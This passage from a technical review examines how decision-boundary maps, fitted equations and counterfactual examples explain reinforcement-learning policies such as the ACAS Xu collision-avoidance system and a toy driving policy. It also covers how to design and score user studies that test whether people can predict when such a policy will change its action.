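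Changing a hidden variable changes this map, as it did for the car. In Julian and colleagues' maps, the region of strong turns shrinks when the aircraft have more time before they lose vertical separation, so an intruder at the same point on the map may no longer require a strong turn.

### The same geometry, different advice

ACAS Xu takes its last advisory as an input to keep its advice consistent from one second to the next. If that advisory was a weak right turn, the map shows a preference for further right turns, which makes the system less likely to reverse from right to left.

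In each state, the system scores every advisory and issues the one with the highest score. One rule penalises "clear of conflict" if an alert is already in force and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other if they flew straight on. In an encounter that Julian and colleagues plotted, that advisory scored about 0 far from the own aircraft, but −15 or lower where the penalty applied. The penalty does not apply when no alert is in force, so the system can continue an alert at positions, headings and speeds that would not have started one.

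The driving policy could work in a similar way. Suppose the left lane is occupied and the car, once braking, stops braking only when the gap exceeds 20 + 3v. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, it would start braking below 30 m and stop above 35 m. At 32 m it could be braking or not, and an observer could not tell which from the positions and speeds of the traffic alone. Although the previous action is a hidden variable here, the operator can usually see it, and a display could use it to pick the right map automatically.

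### Fifty thousand maps

A map of intruder position does not show the other four continuous variables or the previous advisory. With ten values for each variable and five possible previous advisories, a complete set would contain 10⁴ × 5 = 50,000 maps. The grid that Boniol and colleagues describe uses more values for three of the four variables, which gives 39 × 12 × 12 × 10 × 5 = 280,800 maps. Viewing all of these at one per second would take 78 hours.

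Any printed set of maps is therefore a selection, and engineers need a way to choose which maps to include. Boniol and colleagues converted the tables into binary decision diagrams, a compact form that preserves every entry. Their software reorders the variables to make each diagram small, and it consistently put the time until loss of vertical separation near the end. They infer that this variable influences the advisory less than the others do, which suggests that maps for a few of its values might be enough. But the order that keeps a diagram small does not directly measure how often the advisory changes, and the shrinking region of strong turns shows that the variable matters in some places. A more direct test is to take random states, change one hidden variable at a time, and count how often the action changes.

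### Which system is on the map

A map labelled "ACAS Xu" may show any of several systems. The original scores come from dynamic programming, which uses a model of how encounters unfold, not a neural network, to work out the best action in every grid state. These scores took up hundreds of gigabytes, and the developers thinned them to a table of just over 2 GB. For a state between grid points, the table uses the nearest point, so the boundaries on its maps have steps.

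Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the table's scores. The boundaries between its advisories are smooth, and it chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of grid states. It was about 50 times slower than the table, so they later replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation.

Boniol and colleagues found that five of these smaller networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the tables gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where the tables called for a turn. A map drawn from these networks would therefore be least reliable in the regions an operator most needs to know about. Julian and colleagues reported much higher agreement on turns, 90% to 94%, for their large network. Part of the difference may come from the tables, since the five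 that Boniol and colleagues used hold about 450 million states in total and the earlier one held 120 million.

Many researchers work with HCAS, a simplified open-source system inspired by an early prototype of ACAS Xu. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 ft/s and uses 40 networks. Their version has 41 relative headings, so a complete set would contain 41 × 40 = 1,640 maps, but none would show what happens at other speeds. Christensen and colleagues also pair each network with a small table that corrects its errors. The combination is guaranteed to match the original at every grid point, but not at the states in between.

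Even a map of the right table can differ from the system in operation. Julian and colleagues found that the maps of their networks closely matched those of the table, yet simulated flights with the networks had more reversals than expected. The cause was a set of adjustments that the system makes to the scores while it runs. One lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" and weak turns after a strong turn. When they redrew the maps with the adjustments included, the table's region of strong turns grew, but the networks' maps changed much less. After they retrained the networks on the adjusted choices, the maps matched better. To map what an operator will see, an engineer has to query the whole running system, including the adjustments.

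### When another aircraft redraws the map

Each additional aircraft adds variables that the map does not show. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) maps the advisories for an aircraft facing three intruders. Two of the intruders are held at fixed positions, and the map shows the advisory for every possible position of the third. In one map, the fixed intruders are at (600, 600) m and (600, −450) m. Moving the second to (450, −450) m changed the shape of the alert area for the third, even though the third's heading and speed stayed the same.

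These maps show four experimental systems, none of which is ACAS Xu. Two use tables of scores computed by dynamic programming. The other two add a correction from a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. All four can order turns of 5 or 10 degrees per second, much sharper than those of ACAS Xu.

One of the table systems shows why a distant change can redraw a map. It has a table for encounters with a single intruder, looks up each intruder separately, and gives each advisory a the lowest of its scores:

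Q(s, a) ≈ min over intruders i of Qᵢ(sᵢ, a).

It then issues the advisory with the highest result. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores −1 for the third intruder and −2 for the second, while a weak right turn scores −4 and −3. The lowest scores are −2 and −4, so the system issues "clear of conflict". If the second intruder comes closer and its scores fall to −9 and −5, those become the lowest scores, and the system orders the turn. The colour at that point on the map changes even though the third intruder has done nothing new.

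The corrected systems take in about twenty numbers, including the direction and distance from the own aircraft to its destination, and each map varies two of them. Li and colleagues judged from their maps that the correction makes the alert area more compact. At one point, for example, a corrected system gave "clear of conflict" where the table gave a weak right turn. Two pairs of positions can't establish how a system behaves in general, so they also sampled encounters with different numbers of intruders. In these encounters, the corrected systems alerted less often than the table system that takes the lowest score.

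### One equation in place of many maps

If a boundary has a simple shape, one equation can describe it for all values of the hidden variables. For example, d − 3v = 15 describes the driving policy's first limit.

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) developed a method called SILVER that fits such equations. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) describes how it works. For each state, the method calculates the Shapley value of every variable. This is the average change in the policy's output when that variable becomes known, across all the orders in which the variables could become known. The method groups states with similar Shapley values, with one group per action. It then finds a point midway between two groups, converts it back into a state, and fits a linear equation to the boundary states found this way.

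The original method works only for policies with two actions. It assumes that states with similar Shapley values share an action, so a point between the two groups of states must separate the two actions. With more actions, a point can lie near several groups at once, and its position no longer shows which actions it separates. The number of pairs to separate also grows, since n actions make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The five advisories of ACAS Xu, for example, make ten.

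Qian and Zhao extended the method by running the policy at each boundary point to get its action. For the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, this produced 36 points, one for each pair of actions. That is few points for fitting a linear equation with 17 coefficients, one for each of the 16 numbers they extract from the screen plus a constant. The equation also has to produce the number of an action, which treats action 7 as slightly more than action 6, even though the order of the nine joystick moves is meaningless. This does no harm with two actions, since the boundary can be where the result is zero.

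In their later work on ReShap, Qian and colleagues stopped using boundary points and fitted their models to all the states that the policy visits. Linear equations did worst in most of their tests. Most visited states lie far from any change of action, so fitting to all of them also brings back the problem that near-boundary fidelity measures.

An engineer who has already drawn a map can more simply fit the equation to the points the halving procedure located. In the driving example, the 17 points lie within about 3 cm of the true line, and an ordinary straight-line fit recovers d = 15 + 3v almost exactly. The distances between the points and the fitted line also show whether a straight line was a reasonable choice.

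### What the theory of boundaries adds

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* proves the idea behind these maps, that every state not on a boundary has a neighbourhood in which the policy always chooses the same action. A small enough change of state can therefore change the action only at a boundary.

A practitioner can therefore record just the boundaries and one action per region without losing anything. The actions are necessary, although another theorem in the paper treats the boundaries alone as sufficient. If the driving policy swapped braking and changing lane everywhere, all its boundaries would stay in place.

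The theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood, so the nearest change of action could be 100 m away or 1 cm away, and an operator needs to know which. It also gives no way to find or count the boundaries. Other theorems in the paper limit their number, but only for policies with a regular structure, such as a single threshold between neighbouring actions. As printed, one assumption behind the threshold result requires the advantage of a higher-ranked action over a lower-ranked one never to fall as the state rises, and another requires it never to grow. Both can hold only if the advantage stays constant, in which case nothing would make the policy switch actions.

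If a network's scores never differ from the table's by more than ε, the network can choose a different action only where the table's two best scores are within 2ε of each other. An engineer could shade those states on the map as uncertain. But this requires knowing the largest error, and Julian and colleagues report a root-mean-square error, which is a kind of average.

In the paper's experiments, a reconstruction based on 1,000 boundary queries disagreed with the original policy in 0.5% of states, compared with 11.9% for one based on 1,000 random queries. This advantage depended on smooth boundaries. At the largest query budget, the boundary method was wrong in 0.004% of states for smooth policies but 18.6% for fragmented ones. The policies were all artificial and had just two variables, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work on ACAS Xu, which has seven.

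### Reading the time to a switch

A map can also show how soon the action will change:

time to switch ≈ distance to the boundary / rate at which that distance shrinks.

For a car at d = 40 m and v = 5 m/s, which is 10 m from the boundary, this gives the same 2 seconds as before. The reader has to measure along the state's path, because the nearest point on the boundary may lie in another direction.

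If the closing speed also rises at r m/s², the distance to the boundary shrinks at v + 3r. With r = 1, the estimate is 10/8 = 1.25 seconds, close to the exact answer of 1.2. A reader who looked only at the horizontal movement would expect 2 seconds.

Movement in a hidden variable is harder to allow for because the map does not show it. A shrinking gap in the left lane changes only the manoeuvre, but other hidden variables can also change when the action switches. Suppose an intruder is 1,000 m outside the region of strong turns and approaches it at 100 m/s. Going by the map, the switch should come after 10 seconds. If the aircraft are also losing vertical separation, which moves the region's edge outwards at 25 m/s, the switch comes after 8 seconds.

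When the own aircraft turns, several variables change at once. The map keeps the own aircraft at its centre with a fixed heading, so a turn of 3 degrees per second makes everything else rotate around it. The turn alone moves an intruder 2,000 m away sideways across the map at about 105 m/s. It also changes the intruder's relative heading, so after a few seconds the reader needs a different map. The turn is itself an advisory, so the previous advisory changes too, and the reader has to find the time to the next switch from a map for the new advisory.

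Sensor noise makes the map's answer less exact even when nothing unexpected happens. Suppose the car measures the gap ten times a second, with independent errors whose standard deviation is 2 m, and acts as soon as one reading falls below the limit. At a true gap of 31 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, about 31% of readings are below 30 m. If the car approaches from 40 m, it has an even chance of acting within 1.7 seconds, which is 0.3 seconds earlier than the map indicates. ACAS Xu deals with noise by averaging each advisory's score over several possible states, weighted by how likely they are. Near a boundary, the advisory with the best average may differ from the one the map shows at the intruder's most likely position.

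Fragmented regions cause another kind of error. If the path crosses small patches where the policy chooses a different action, the first switch happens at the nearest patch, and the policy may switch back moments later. A coarse grid can miss these patches altogether. Julian and colleagues saw scattered changes in their map of a head-on encounter when they removed connections from their large network to speed it up. Removing 40% of the connections barely changed the map, but removing 80% changed it drastically, with sporadic changes across the whole map.

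Where the movement is uncertain, a minimum time before the action changes may be more useful than a best estimate. If the closing speed can't rise faster than 3 m/s², the driving policy at d = 40 m and v = 5 m/s will keep its lane and speed for at least 0.67 seconds, whatever the car ahead does. This calculation needs a limit on how fast each variable can change, and either an equation for the boundary or a map for each closing speed.

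### Whether people can predict from a map

Julian et al. and Li et al. used their maps to compare collision avoidance systems. Neither group tested whether someone who had studied a map could predict an advisory or when it would change.

Qian and colleagues tested people with trees and equations, not maps. Participants saw selected states from Atari games together with the readable copy of the policy, and had to work out by hand which action it would choose. In a separate task they watched clips of play and rated how much they trusted the player. The first task measures whether people can apply a rule in front of them, which is easier than remembering a boundary while traffic moves. A test with maps would also have to vary the quantities each map holds fixed. Someone who had memorised the driving map for L = 30 m could answer every question about d and v correctly and still mispredict the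 next manoeuvre once a car came up in the left lane.

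## Showing the nearest situation in which the policy would act differently

A counterfactual example is a changed version of the current state in which the policy would choose another action, for example "If the gap were 29 m instead of 40 m, the car would change lane." A boundary map, by contrast, covers a wide range of states, most of them unlike the one an operator is facing.

### The smallest change

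Many different changes would flip the action, so engineers look for the changed state s′ that is closest to the current state s:

minimise dist(s, s′), subject to π(s′) ≠ π(s) and s′ being possible.

The last condition rules out, for instance, a negative gap or two cars in the same place. An engineer interested in a particular action a′ can require π(s′) = a′ instead of π(s′) ≠ π(s).

Take the driving policy at d = 40 m and v = 5 m/s, with a gap of L = 60 m in the left lane, where the car keeps its lane and speed. If only one variable may change:

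- The gap d must fall by 10 m, to just under 30 m.
- The closing speed v must rise by 3.33 m/s, to just over 8.33 m/s.
- No change in L alone makes a difference.

Changing either d or v in this way makes the car change lane. It brakes only if L also falls below 25 m. The nearest example therefore leaves out the left lane, even though that lane determines whether the car changes lane or brakes.

### Metres against metres per second

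Whether a 10 m change in the gap is smaller than a 3.33 m/s change in the closing speed depends on how many metres count as much as 1 m/s. If 1 m counts as much, the change in speed is smaller. If 5 m count as much, the change in speed is equivalent to 16.7 m, so the change in the gap is smaller. The two changes are equal at 3 m. An engineer could also use the straight-line distance √(Δd² + Δv²), with 1 m counting as much as 1 m/s. The nearest example then changes both variables, to a gap of about 39 m and a closing speed of about 8 m/s.

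One way to make the units comparable is to divide each difference by how much that variable usually varies. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) uses the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a value from the median. Even with the same policy and current state, the nearest example can depend on which traffic data is used to calculate this deviation. In flowing traffic, the deviation might be 12 m for gaps and 2 m/s for closing speeds, and the nearest example would change the gap. In stop-and-go traffic, it might be 5 m and 4 m/s, and the nearest example would change the speed.

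*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) counts steps on a grid of states instead. The program runs the policy on every state one step away, then two, and so on, so it is certain to find the nearest change. But which change is nearest depends on the step sizes. With steps of 1 m and 1 m/s, the driving policy first acts differently at a closing speed of 9 m/s, four steps away. With steps of 5 m and 1 m/s, three different changes tie for nearest at three steps.

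People may also judge closeness differently from a mathematical measure. In a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the mathematically nearest example in only 63.81% of cases.

### Altering a game screen

It is easy to check whether three numbers describe a possible traffic situation, but much harder when the state is an image with thousands of pixels. A change too faint to see can also flip an image-based policy's action, and showing a person that change would explain nothing to them.

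Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, therefore search a compressed description of the image instead of its pixels. For Atari games, their method works like this:

1. One network reduces the screen to 16 numbers. Training removes as much information as possible about which action the policy will choose.
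2. Another network reduces the policy's internal activity to 128 numbers. A search shifts these numbers as little as possible while making the desired action more likely.
3. A generator draws a new screen from the 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

Thirty people rated the realism of generated and real Space Invaders screens on a scale from 1 to 6. The generated screens averaged 4.00 and the real ones 4.97. Some generated screens were clearly impossible, such as one from the game Seaquest that showed the player's submarine in two places at once. Real screens avoid this problem but may be far from the current state. Even among 25 million recorded screens, the nearest one where the policy acted differently sometimes came from after the game had restarted.

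The generator also never checks that the policy would take the desired action on the new screen. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, found that the policy did so for only 17% to 28% of screens. Their method sorts screens by the action the policy chooses, then trains a network to convert a screen from one group to another, much as image software can turn a horse into a zebra. A second network judges whether the result looks real and which action it belongs to. The first network must also be able to convert the new screen back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method raised the success rate to between 46% and 70%, depending on the policy.

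A person who studied these screens would still learn something false from 30% to 54% of them. Engineers could avoid most of that by running the policy on each screen and discarding the failures. A still image also can't show motion. The game policies take four successive screens as input, and Huber and colleagues tested each generated screen by repeating it four times, as if nothing were moving. In the driving example, a still image could show a gap of 30 m but not a closing speed of 8.33 m/s.

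### A changed state that the traffic could reach

A possible state may still be unreachable from the current one. The driving policy would act at a gap of 40 m and a closing speed just over 8.33 m/s, but the gap shrinks as the closing speed rises, so the car can't reach that speed with the gap still at 40 m. If the car ahead brakes at 1 m/s², the policy acts when the gap is about 33.5 m and the closing speed is about 6.2 m/s, a state that neither of the single-variable examples shows.

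Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, look for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one in which the policy chooses the desired action. They give each sequence a penalty

αR + βF + γS,

where α, β and γ are weights, and choose the sequence with the lowest total. The three terms are:

- R, reachability, is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
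- F is higher when the policy is less likely to take those actions itself. Gajcin and Dusparic call this term fidelity, but it has nothing to do with how well a surrogate matches a policy.
- S is the share of simulated runs in which the policy does not choose the desired action at the end. A low S means high certainty.

Suppose the driving policy makes a decision every half second. After five decisions to keep its lane and speed, the gap has shrunk from 40 m to 27.5 m, and the car changes lane. F is zero if the policy is certain to take those five actions. If, in 3 of 10 simulated runs, the car ahead speeds up and the gap never shrinks to 27.5 m, S is 0.3. Unlike the plain minimal change, this example also gives the operator a time, 2.5 seconds.

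In a small grid game, the policy chose the desired action in every example from RACCER and in 58% of those from GANterfactual-RL, which was designed for images. But RACCER found an example in only 75.4% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, a well-trained policy would never choose the desired action.

### Prediction, diagnosis and satisfaction

RACCER, GANterfactual-RL and Olson and colleagues' method have all been through user studies, as have two methods that look backwards from a failure.

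In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) take the last five decisions before a simulated car crash and search for a similar sequence that avoids it. Participants saw ten crashes with explanations, then nine without. One group's explanations included the alternative action, such as slowing down, while the other group's showed only which decision to change.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) pair a world model, a network that predicts how an action will change the surroundings, with a second network that runs in reverse. The second network generates the scene in which the policy would have taken the action the user expected, but the method does not search for the smallest change that would lead to that action. Participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee after someone had moved, removed or blocked an object,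 and then had to choose the cause from 16 combinations of object and event.

| Study | Task | Result with counterfactual examples | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajcin and Dusparic, RACCER | Prediction: name the policy's action in new states | 76.19% correct (63 people) | 70.94% with GANterfactual-RL examples (58 people) |
| Olson and colleagues | Diagnosis: pick the faulty one of two policies | 90% correct (30 people) | 57% for the same people beforehand |
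| Huber and colleagues | Diagnosis: name what matters most to each of three policies | 1.65 out of 3 (23 people) | 0.8 with no examples (30 people), 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' method (28 people) |
| Singh and colleagues | Diagnosis: find the cause of a failure | 64.86% correct (37 people) | 26.52% without the generated scenes (33 people) |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, ACTER | Diagnosis: find the decision to change | 42.59% correct | 42.22% without the alternative action (60 people in both groups together) |

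Only the RACCER study measured how well people predicted a policy's actions. For each of two policies, participants saw ten states with two counterfactual examples each, then named the policy's action in ten new states without help. The RACCER group got about one more answer in twenty right than the other group. The difference was statistically significant, but every participant saw explanations, so the study can't show whether either kind of example is better than none. Gajcin and Dusparic describe screening the examples for realism but not for whether they changed the policy's action, so the RACCER group may have done better simply because the policy did act differently in its examples. Participants also predicted only which action the policy would take, not when that action would change.

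Outside reinforcement learning, the evidence on prediction is mixed. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews several studies, including one by van der Waa and colleagues on an app that advises people with diabetes about insulin. In that study, counterfactual explanations did not help participants predict outcomes any better than no explanation did, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. Olson and colleagues decided against a prediction test for their Atari policies because earlier work had found that people using explanations to predict actions in such games sometimes did worse than random guessing.

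The results for diagnosis are stronger, though the tasks were often well suited to the explanations. In Olson and colleagues' study, the faulty policy could not see its own ship, and the ship never moved in that policy's counterfactual examples. Participants saw ten examples for each policy, which was enough to notice the pattern. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since a second group of 30 people, who saw the nearest real screens, fell from 63% correct to 47%. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained their robot on a fixed layout, so the generated scenes showed roughly how the room used to look, and participants could spot the difference. A driving policy trained on varied traffic has no single layout that people could use for comparison.

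Huber and colleagues excluded people who had not looked at any of the counterfactual examples. This check could not exclude anyone from the group without examples, so the remaining participants in the other groups may have been more diligent than that group. In the ACTER study, participants who had seen the alternative actions were no better at preventing the crash. They found a correction in 17.03% of cases, compared with 18.5% in the other group.

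Participants' satisfaction with explanations often did not match their performance. ACTER's participants rated the explanations with alternatives as more useful and felt more confident in their understanding, but did no better on the task. In Huber and colleagues' study, the group with the best scores was no more satisfied than the group without examples. RACCER's participants found its explanations more useful. When asked which of two policies suited a given goal, however, they chose correctly in 53.17% of cases, against 58.62% in the comparison group, which was not a significant difference. Singh and colleagues' study was the only one where better diagnosis clearly went with higher satisfaction and trust, and its participants also reported a lower workload.

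### One point on a boundary

A single counterfactual example gives the position of one point on the boundary, and the reader has to guess the rest. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, argue that people fill in the rest with assumptions that may be false. They use loan decisions, but the same assumptions can be tested on the driving policy. Suppose an operator learns that at 5 m/s the car would change lane if the gap fell from 40 m to just under 30 m. The operator might assume that:

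- A larger change in the same direction has the same effect. This is true here, since the car would act at any smaller gap.
- The limit stays the same when another variable changes a little. This is false, since at 6 m/s the limit is 33 m.
- The same change works from similar states. This is false, since taking 10 m off a gap of 45 m leaves 35 m, and the car carries on.

The first assumption can also fail when the boundary is more irregular. Günther and colleagues show a model in which working more hours changes a rejection to an approval, but working even more hours changes it back to a rejection.

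Several simple rules can also fit the same example. Besides the fixed 30 m limit, an operator might conclude that the car acts when it is six seconds from a collision. This rule is correct at 5 m/s, but at 8 m/s it gives a limit of 48 m, while the policy acts at 39 m.

### Several examples, pairs and regions

Adding the other single-variable example, a gap of 40 m at 8.33 m/s, rules out both guesses. If the boundary is straight, it also determines the whole line. The limit rises by 10 m when the closing speed rises by 3.33 m/s, or 3 m for each 1 m/s, which gives d = 15 + 3v. A third example at 2 m/s, where the limit is 21 m, would test whether the boundary is straight.

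With one example on each side of the boundary, the reader knows its position to within the gap between them. At 5 m/s, for example, the car keeps its lane at 31 m and changes lane at 29 m. The current state and one counterfactual example also form such a pair, but with a wider gap. Someone who knows only that the car keeps its lane at 40 m and changes lane at 29 m might place the boundary halfway, at about 35 m, and expect the change one second too early.

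An engineer can also describe a region instead of a point. For the driving policy, two such statements could be:

- The car keeps its lane and speed while the gap is at least 36 m and the closing speed is at most 7 m/s.
- The car changes lane if the gap is below 30 m, the closing speed is at least 5 m/s and the gap in the left lane is at least 25 m.

Both are true throughout their regions, but neither covers a gap of 33 m at 6.5 m/s, so the reader knows where the explanation stops applying. Günther and colleagues recommend stating such limits alongside every counterfactual example. Elashkin and Grumberg's program finds the region of connected states in which the action stays the same. For a simulated taxi, one "drive south" decision held across 125 states, while "pick up the passenger" held across only 3, which differed just in the passenger's destination. The search takes longer as the region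 grows. Elashkin and Grumberg did not test the regions on people.

The best evidence that regions help comes from loan decisions. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people explanations of rejected applications that used either single points or ranges of values. Those who saw ranges answered questions about the system more accurately and with more confidence. VanNostrand and colleagues also cite a study by Bove and colleagues in which several counterfactual points improved understanding more than one did.

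Repeating the same target value across several examples had a smaller effect. Warren and colleagues had 207 people learn to predict a model's judgements about income. One group saw a separate counterfactual for each person, such as working 45 hours a week for one and 62 for another. Two other groups saw the same values for everyone in a set of similar people, and one of these was also given a hint that the people were related. In the final test, the group with separate counterfactuals scored 81.6%, the group with shared values scored 83.9%, and the group that also got the hint scored 83.2%. These differences were not significant, perhaps because participants were already right about 80% of the time at the start.

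None of these studies tested pairs of situations on either side of a decision boundary, and none required participants to watch a situation change. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning have so far run only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. ACTER used a simulated highway, which is closer to real traffic, but its participants studied crashes that had already happened.

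## Designing a test of whether people can anticipate the policy

To test whether people can anticipate a policy, researchers ask them whether it is about to change its action and, if so, when, then compare their answers with what the policy does. Several design choices can each make a useless explanation look successful.

### Who takes part and what they see

Participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation. Engineers who do well with a boundary map may already know how such policies work, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a driver would do with the same map.

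Experience with a system doesn't guarantee knowledge of it. In *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) surveyed 102 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping assistance and 262 drivers who had never used either. The owners knew no more than the non-users about what the systems could do, but were more inclined to say the systems had a given ability. A test should therefore measure what people know at the start and randomly assign who sees the explanation.

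Every group should also watch the same clips of the policy for the same length of time, because people learn from watching. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), people repeatedly encountered an autonomous car that was trying to make them slow down. By the end they passed it more often, though nobody had explained its behaviour to them. If researchers test only one group, before and after an explanation, they may credit the explanation with what people learned through practice.

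### Reading the answer or remembering the rule

If participants can still see the decision tree, as in Qian and colleagues' ReShap study, the test measures only whether they can read it. A test of training material should take the explanation away first, preferably at least a day before the test. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested people immediately and again 24 to 36 hours later.

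An explanation that will be displayed during operation can stay in view during the test, but it may then simply give the answer. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people clips of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. With no signal, people were right about 14% of the time. They were right 44% of the time when the robot leaned or gestured before moving, and 88% when it carried a text display with phrases such as "TURNING LEFT". The display would help pedestrians, who could also read it in the street. But it didn't teach people how the robot decides, so the 88% is not evidence that they could predict the robot without the display.

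### Which situations to ask about

Many situations are so easy that a wrong rule gives the right answer. For example, when the gap is 80 m and the closing speed is 2 m/s, someone who believes in the fixed 30 m limit correctly predicts that the driving policy will carry on.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) measured how much people's accuracy depends on the difficulty of the test. In the study, 216 participants watched a simulated robot cross several grids, then predicted its path on grids they had not seen. A grid counted as easy if many of the beliefs that a viewer might still hold about the robot after watching it would lead to the right path. Participants got 86% of the easy grids right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

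Which teaching method looked better also depended on the grids. One method picked demonstrations that should surprise viewers, given what they had already seen, and the other used a simpler rule. The surprising demonstrations did worse on easy grids (83% against 90%) and better on hard grids (44% against 37%), with no significant difference overall. A study with only easy grids would have made the simpler rule look better, even though it did worse on hard ones.

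Tests can also be too hard. Narayan compared three methods of teaching people how two simulated robots behave and found no significant difference between the methods among 39 participants. One task may have been too easy and the other too difficult for a difference to appear. With only 12 to 14 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. A small pilot can identify scenes that almost everyone gets right or wrong.

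Test questions should not reuse scenes from the explanation, since people can recall the answer without understanding the rule. In one task in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, participants saw an explanation of a failure on one map and then answered questions about a second map.

A policy that follows common sense causes a different problem, because people can predict it without an explanation. Both Lee and colleagues and Narayan replaced objects such as mud with coloured shapes so that participants couldn't guess how the robot would treat them. This works, but it also prevents participants from applying knowledge that operators would use in real traffic. An alternative is to keep the cars and include scenes where the policy does something unexpected. For example, with a gap of 16 m and a closing speed of zero, the driving policy carries on, while many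 drivers would expect it to back off.

### Pairs of scenes that differ in one vehicle

One way to control for easy states and common sense is to test people on pairs of scenes. The participant sees a scene and the policy's action in it, then a second scene in which one nearby vehicle has changed speed or position. The participant then predicts whether the policy will switch to a different action. In half the pairs, the change crosses a decision boundary.

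The table below has six pairs for the driving policy, where d is the gap ahead, v the closing speed and L the gap in the left lane. The last column shows how someone who believes in a fixed 30 m limit would answer.

| Change to one vehicle | Held fixed | Policy's actions | Correct answer | Fixed 30 m rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows, v from 5 to 9 m/s | d = 40 m, L = 60 m | keep, then change lane | switch | same |
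| Car ahead slows, v from 4 to 8 m/s | d = 41 m, L = 60 m | keep in both | same | same |
| Car ahead is closer, d from 38 to 28 m | v = 5 m/s, L = 60 m | keep, then change lane | switch | switch |
| Car ahead is closer, d from 36 to 26 m | v = 3 m/s, L = 60 m | keep in both | same | switch |
| Car on the left is closer, L from 40 to 20 m | d = 25 m, v = 5 m/s | change lane, then brake | switch | switch |
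| Car on the left is closer, L from 40 to 20 m | d = 40 m, v = 5 m/s | keep in both | same | same |

Each change appears twice at the same size, once with a switch and once without, so people can't infer the answer from its size. In the first four rows, d in the second scene is always 2 m above or below the limit. All six changes make the traffic look more dangerous. Someone who assumes that the car reacts whenever things get worse would answer "switch" every time and get three right. Someone who applies the fixed 30 m rule would get four right. Only someone who knows how the limit depends on closing speed, and when the left lane matters, can reliably get all six right. A full test would also need changes that make the traffic safer, or people could learn that every change is for the worse.

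*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes a related measure, in which participants pick the change to a situation that would alter the policy's action. Gyevnar and Towers warn that a counterfactual explanation often contains the answer to this question, so the test pairs have to differ from any examples in the explanation.

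### The time limit and the comparison group

A test for operators should impose a realistic time limit. Anyone who has read the rule can calculate 15 + 3v with a pencil and unlimited time, but the driver in the earlier example has 2 seconds. Ideally, the test would also give operators another task to do at the same time, as simulators for air traffic controllers can.

To test timing, the researcher can play a clip at normal speed and stop it before the policy switches. Participants then say whether it will switch in the next few seconds and, if so, when. If the clip continued until the car began to brake, participants could answer correctly by reacting quickly to the braking instead of predicting it.

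Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group without an explanation to see how well people do unaided. Comparing scores with random guessing isn't enough, because people's unaided performance varies between tasks. In Cohen and colleagues' study, people without a signal did slightly worse than if they had guessed among the six possible answers, which would have been right about 17% of the time. Warren and colleagues' participants, however, were far above chance from the outset, at about 80%. In such a task, a score of 80% with an explanation could mean that the explanation taught people nothing.

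### Scoring switches and false alarms

Suppose a test has 10 pairs in which the policy switches and 10 in which it doesn't. A participant notices 8 of the 10 switches and reports a switch in 3 of the other 10 pairs. The hit rate H is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.3. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity called d-prime, or d′:

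d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution lies. Since z(0.8) = 0.842 and z(0.3) = −0.524, the participant's sensitivity is about 1.37. A sensitivity of 0 means that the participant cannot tell switches from non-switches.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that most simple scores mix sensitivity with response bias, a general tendency to give one answer. They describe a separate measure of bias, c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2. For this participant c is about −0.16, a slight lean towards answering "switch". DeGuzman and Donmez separated sensitivity from bias in their survey, so they could tell that owners were more favourable to the systems but did not know more about them.

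Plain accuracy has the same weakness as overall fidelity. If only 5% of scenes contain a switch, someone who always answers "no change" is right 95% of the time without detecting any switches. The participant above, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, would detect 80% of the switches but be right only 70.5% of the time overall (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.7).

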